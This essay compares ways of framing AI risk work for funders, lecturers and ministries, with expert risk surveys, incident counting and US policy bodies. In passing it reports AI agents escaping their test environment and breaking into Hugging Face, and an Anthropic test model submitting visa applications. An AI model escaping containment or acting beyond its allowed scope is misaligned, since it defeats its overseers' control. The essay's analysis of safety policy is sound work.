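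Governments that disagree about priorities can accept the list because it does not rank any problem above the others. A minister who worries about fraud and one who worries about rogue AI can read the same summary of the evidence. The list covers far more than existential safety does, although the 2026 version is limited to risks from the most capable systems and drops the 2025 sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment.

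A list without priorities doesn't help anyone divide a budget. A funder could split $10 million equally among the eight risks, and nothing in the list would count against it. Annual editions also go out of date quickly. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 edition's judgement that today's systems cannot make humanity lose control. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that by September OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development because its agents had escaped their intended environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The judgement may still be right, since one break-in is much less serious than humanity losing control, but a funder would want newer evidence for it.

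### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades, because someone has to turn new methods into products, and then hospitals, banks and factories have to reorganise their work around them. They think people can keep control throughout, using familiar tools such as audits, automatic cut-offs and limits on what each system may do.

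"AI as Normal Technology" puts uncertainty first and looks for policies that help however AI develops. An AI model asked to write an email cannot tell whether the email is part of a fraud, so the paper favours improving the software that scans incoming mail. Its approach includes downstream defences like this, along with incident reporting, technical expertise in government and competition between AI companies. It excludes plans to confine powerful AI to a few trusted developers. If AI is a normal technology, such plans concentrate power and create single points of failure, so preparing for a superintelligence could make society more fragile.

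*Radical Optionality* takes a similar position from a legal perspective. It argues that governments should prepare to regulate before they know which rules they will need, by building institutions with flexible powers and good access to information.

Much of this work would be worth doing under any heading, but the forecast behind it looks weaker than it did in 2025, at least as it applies to AI research. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, quote Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark as saying that AI systems capable of fully improving themselves are now more likely in 2027 than in 2028. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but he also cites AI's recent breakthroughs in mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that hospitals will still change slowly. That would offer little protection if the danger began inside an AI company,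 because AI companies adopt their own systems at once.

### Preparing for an intelligence explosion

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could soon do so much research that the world would get a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At ten times the speed, the 13 days of the Cuban Missile Crisis would last about 31 hours. Governments would face new weapons, attempts to seize power, claims to resources in space and AI systems that might deserve rights, with little time to think about any of them.

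This heading organises work mainly around the speed of change. It includes work that an existential safety fund would often reject, such as research on the legal status of digital beings. It also covers opportunities as well as dangers; one opportunity is using AI to help people reason and negotiate. It does not prioritise present harms such as biased hiring software.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against concentrating on alignment and leaving the other problems to aligned superintelligence, because some will arrive before it can help and some early choices will be hard to reverse. For example, if the first countries to reach the asteroids get to keep them, good advice ten years later may come too late. This is a good reason to start on decisions with a deadline, but a weaker one to start on everything else. Their programme also depends more heavily on fast progress than existential safety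 does, since people could also lose control slowly. MacAskill gives a separate argument for looking beyond survival in his later "Better Futures" essays.

The next table applies the five headings to the same six projects. Each verdict is an estimate of whether a fund with that heading would support the project.

| Project | Existential safety | AI security | International report's list | Normal technology | Intelligence explosion |
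|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Detect deception by AI agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as ordinary monitoring | Yes |
| Stop insiders from using AI to seize power | Yes, if permanent dictatorship counts | Only if the insiders are not the government | Has no section of its own | Yes, by spreading power | Yes |
| Help workers whom AI replaces | Only if it protects their political power | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
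| Audit hiring software for bias | Only the inspection methods | No | Not since 2025 | Yes | No |
| Study the legal status of AI systems | Only if they might replace people | No | No | No | Yes |

The first two rows show how much work the headings share. An organisation that does only this shared work can choose whichever name attracts the best staff.

### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

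The most common objection to organising around existential risk is that the risk is speculative. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody yet knows whether the risk of catastrophic misalignment is above zero, whereas criminals certainly exist.

The largest body of expert opinion comes from late 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), they asked some participants how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Other participants received different wordings of the question.

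| What researchers gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than two of the medians because a minority gave very high answers. In the last row, the median for extinction through losing control of AI is twice the median for AI-caused extinction of any kind, even though losing control is only one of the ways it could happen and so cannot be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference with samples this large. The wording seems to have suggested a danger that some researchers would not otherwise have considered.

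The survey is now three years old, and only about 15 per cent of the people invited took part, but it remains the usual benchmark. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* compared the survey's results with answers to the same question from 241 AI models built by 33 developers. The models' answers are not independent evidence, because the models were trained on what people have written about the subject.

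Answers also depend on who is asked. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to a slightly different question was 50.5 per cent, but most people who attend such events are already worried.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. It suggests that ignorance explains part of the disagreement. This may be true, but worried people also have more reason to read about AI safety, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations.

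Well-known researchers' estimates do not settle it either, because they differ widely. According to Axios, Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99 per cent, Geoffrey Hinton says 10 to 20 per cent, and Yann LeCun thinks it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton calls all such numbers wild guesses. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that people mean different things by "doom", so some of these figures refer to different events. Opinions can also change. Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop gradually and safely, warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

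Whether a grant is good value depends partly on which estimate of the risk is right. To match bed nets in the earlier comparison, a $10 million grant has to lower the chance of extinction by about one in four million. If the total risk is 5 per cent, the grant must remove one part in 200,000 of it. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, the grant must remove one part in 4,000, which is a lot to expect of one research team. But a higher risk does not always make a grant better value, because someone who thinks extinction is 99 per cent likely probably also thinks that little can be done.

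The disagreement is therefore a reason to prefer projects that would be worth their cost even if the low estimates are right. It is a poor reason to spend nothing, which makes sense only if one is confident that the risk is tiny or that no project can reduce it.

### Judging success when nothing happens

If humanity survives the next ten years, that alone won't show that an existential safety programme worked, because the danger may have been imaginary.

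Survival is very weak evidence either way. Imagine that a programme has either cut the yearly risk of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent or done nothing, and that both seem equally likely at the start. Ten years of survival are then only slightly more probable if it worked:

(0.995 / 0.99)¹⁰ ≈ 1.05

An observer should raise the probability that the programme worked from 50 per cent to about 51 per cent.

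A funder can learn far more about whether the work is succeeding from one year of counting serious incidents, such as agents escaping their test environments, than from a decade of survival. Suppose success would cut the expected number of incidents from 20 a year to 10, and nine happen next year. Assuming incidents are independent, that count is about 43 times as likely if the work succeeded as if it failed.

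This is the best available reply, but it has two weaknesses. Better reporting raises the count even when AI is getting safer, so somebody has to check how incidents come to light. Also, fewer small incidents might not mean less risk of a large one, because an AI system clever enough to be dangerous might cause no small incidents at all. A funder should count incidents and commission tests in which experts try to defeat a safeguard.

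Success is easier to measure under other headings, but only for part of the work. An AI security institute can count frauds, but it cannot observe whether it prevented a biological attack that nobody attempted. People preparing for an intelligence explosion have even less to measure.

### How policy institutions divide the subject

Another objection is that the word "existential" makes officials stop listening. *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, an article from the Washington think tank Brookings, says policymakers tend to dismiss such concerns as "overblown and speculative" and moved away from them at the 2025 Paris summit. It endorses the shift for now because urgent risks deserve most of policymakers' time, but argues that they should also understand the existential threat.

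Policy discussions still use the word "existential". Brookings' 2026 collection of scholars' views, *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?*, covers both the size of the danger and what regulators should do. *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (Brookings, 2026) considers whether existential fears are overshadowing immediate threats, and discusses both competition with China and runaway AI. This divides the subject differently from the way researchers do. Alignment and governance are not separate subjects, and the main headings are things a government could do or might fear. Politicians also use the word. Hashim and Irwin quote Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for a Senate seat in Michigan, who called for a ban on superintelligent AI and described it as "the existential crisis of our time".

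The Trump administration avoids the word in its own plans and still covers some of the substance. Its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first official meeting on 15 October 2026. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, it has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI, which takes it to 12 February 2027. It began by commissioning a report from the president's science advisers on three areas:

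- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which have both peaceful and harmful uses
- control of AI models, and accountability for them

The last of these leaves room for the concerns of people who study loss of control. The force's first case, an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, is already a practical example. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Emil Michael, a defence official, will build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. The system could supply the incident counts that an existential safety programme needs, if the government publishes them.

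Other bodies deal with everyday harms. In the same week, for example, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law over claims that ChatGPT harms children. Nobody in the three areas is assigned to study permanent dictatorship or people's gradual loss of influence, and the intelligence chief who chairs the force would be an odd choice for that work.

The force is also weak. It has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, and its members did not discuss new laws at their first meeting. One of its working groups deals with an accord that AI chief executives signed in September. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets the companies decide how much oversight they get. The administration also regards slowing down as a threat in itself because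 it believes China would not pause, and changing the word "existential" would not remove that disagreement.

Advocates can describe their concerns in different terms when they talk to officials. The Federation of American Scientists puts AI under "global risk", and its *Converging Risks* (2026) describes a programme that also covers nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid strikes. Its *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026), produced with the Future of Life Institute, breaks risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence, a scheme that national security officials already use. The institute thus runs "existential safety" fellowships for researchers but has helped produce work for policymakers under a different heading. That seems sensible, provided that the work for policymakers still covers loss of control.

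### What high stakes might seem to justify

If one percentage point of extinction risk is worth 82 million lives, almost any action that removes it can look justified, including sabotage or war. Critch supports talking openly about existential safety, but only if it does not lead to extremist actions. He has argued in particular against AI developers planning to use a powerful system to shut down everyone else's projects by force. Rivals and governments who suspected such a plan would trust the developer less and might race harder, so the plan could do damage even if nobody carried it out.

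Calculations used to justify drastic measures usually leave out such reactions. Suppose that sabotaging a rival's data centre has a 90 per cent chance of cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and a 10 per cent chance of starting a conflict that raises it by ten points. The sabotage would then raise the expected risk by 0.1 points.

When groups act independently, the risk that at least one acts on a mistake also grows with their number. If ten groups consider a harmful act of sabotage, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it would help, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 65 per cent. The group that acts will tend to be the one that made the largest mistake. This is a strong reason to leave coercion to lawful governments, and for a fund to state in its grant agreements that it will not pay for violence, sabotage or other crimes.

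Rules of this kind may fail to restrain a few of the people who believe the world is about to end. But other headings carry the same danger. Governments have often used "security" to excuse drastic measures, and in Barnett and Scher's scenario, countries threaten to wreck one another's AI projects as a security policy.

### Three decisions

A grantmaking foundation has $20 million a year for AI and wants to reduce the chance of disaster. It has no government ties and can wait years for results. "Existential safety" suits it because its reviewers need a purpose precise enough to reject good projects that belong elsewhere. Its call for proposals should list the outcomes it wants to prevent and invite research on law and policy.

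The foundation should switch to resilience if its trustees put the total risk at 0.1 per cent and no applicant can explain how a grant would reduce it even slightly. Resilience grants can be useful even when there is no catastrophe to prevent. If the trustees expect humanity to survive but think early decisions about AI's legal status will shape everything that follows, MacAskill and Moorhouse's heading fits their beliefs better. A rule that every grant must show results within three years would also count against existential safety.

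Two university lecturers who want to run a seminar and supervise student projects need to attract computer scientists, lawyers and people who have never thought about extinction. For them, "AI safety" is a better name than "existential safety". They could use the eight risks in the International AI Safety Report as a syllabus, with existential safety as one strand. The report doesn't prioritise the risks, but this matters little because the lecturers can choose the order of topics themselves.

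The lecturers could ask new members, anonymously, how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. If most answer 50 per cent, like the Harvard audience, the group is attracting people who already agree, and its publicity needs to change. If no student is working on loss of control or severe misuse after a year, the lecturers should give that work its own supervisor and budget. A group made up of doctoral students who already work on extinction risk could use "existential safety" from the start, since the term wouldn't put any of them off.

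If a ministry is setting up an institute of 100 people to test advanced models, the institute will need secret information, cooperation from police and intelligence agencies, and a remit that will survive a change of government. "AI security" is a suitable label for its work. Its founding document should list loss of control caused by the models themselves, as the British statement to Parliament did, because a later minister under pressure could otherwise move all the staff to work on fraud. The ministry might also reserve a fixed share of the technical staff, perhaps a third, for work on loss of control.

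The choice would change if the institute had to judge AI systems that its own defence partners wanted to buy, because it would need more independence and a name that did not suggest it was on their side. "Security" is also a poor label for talks with rival governments, which may assume that they are the threat. "Extinction risk" would be a better label for those talks, because neither side wants extinction.
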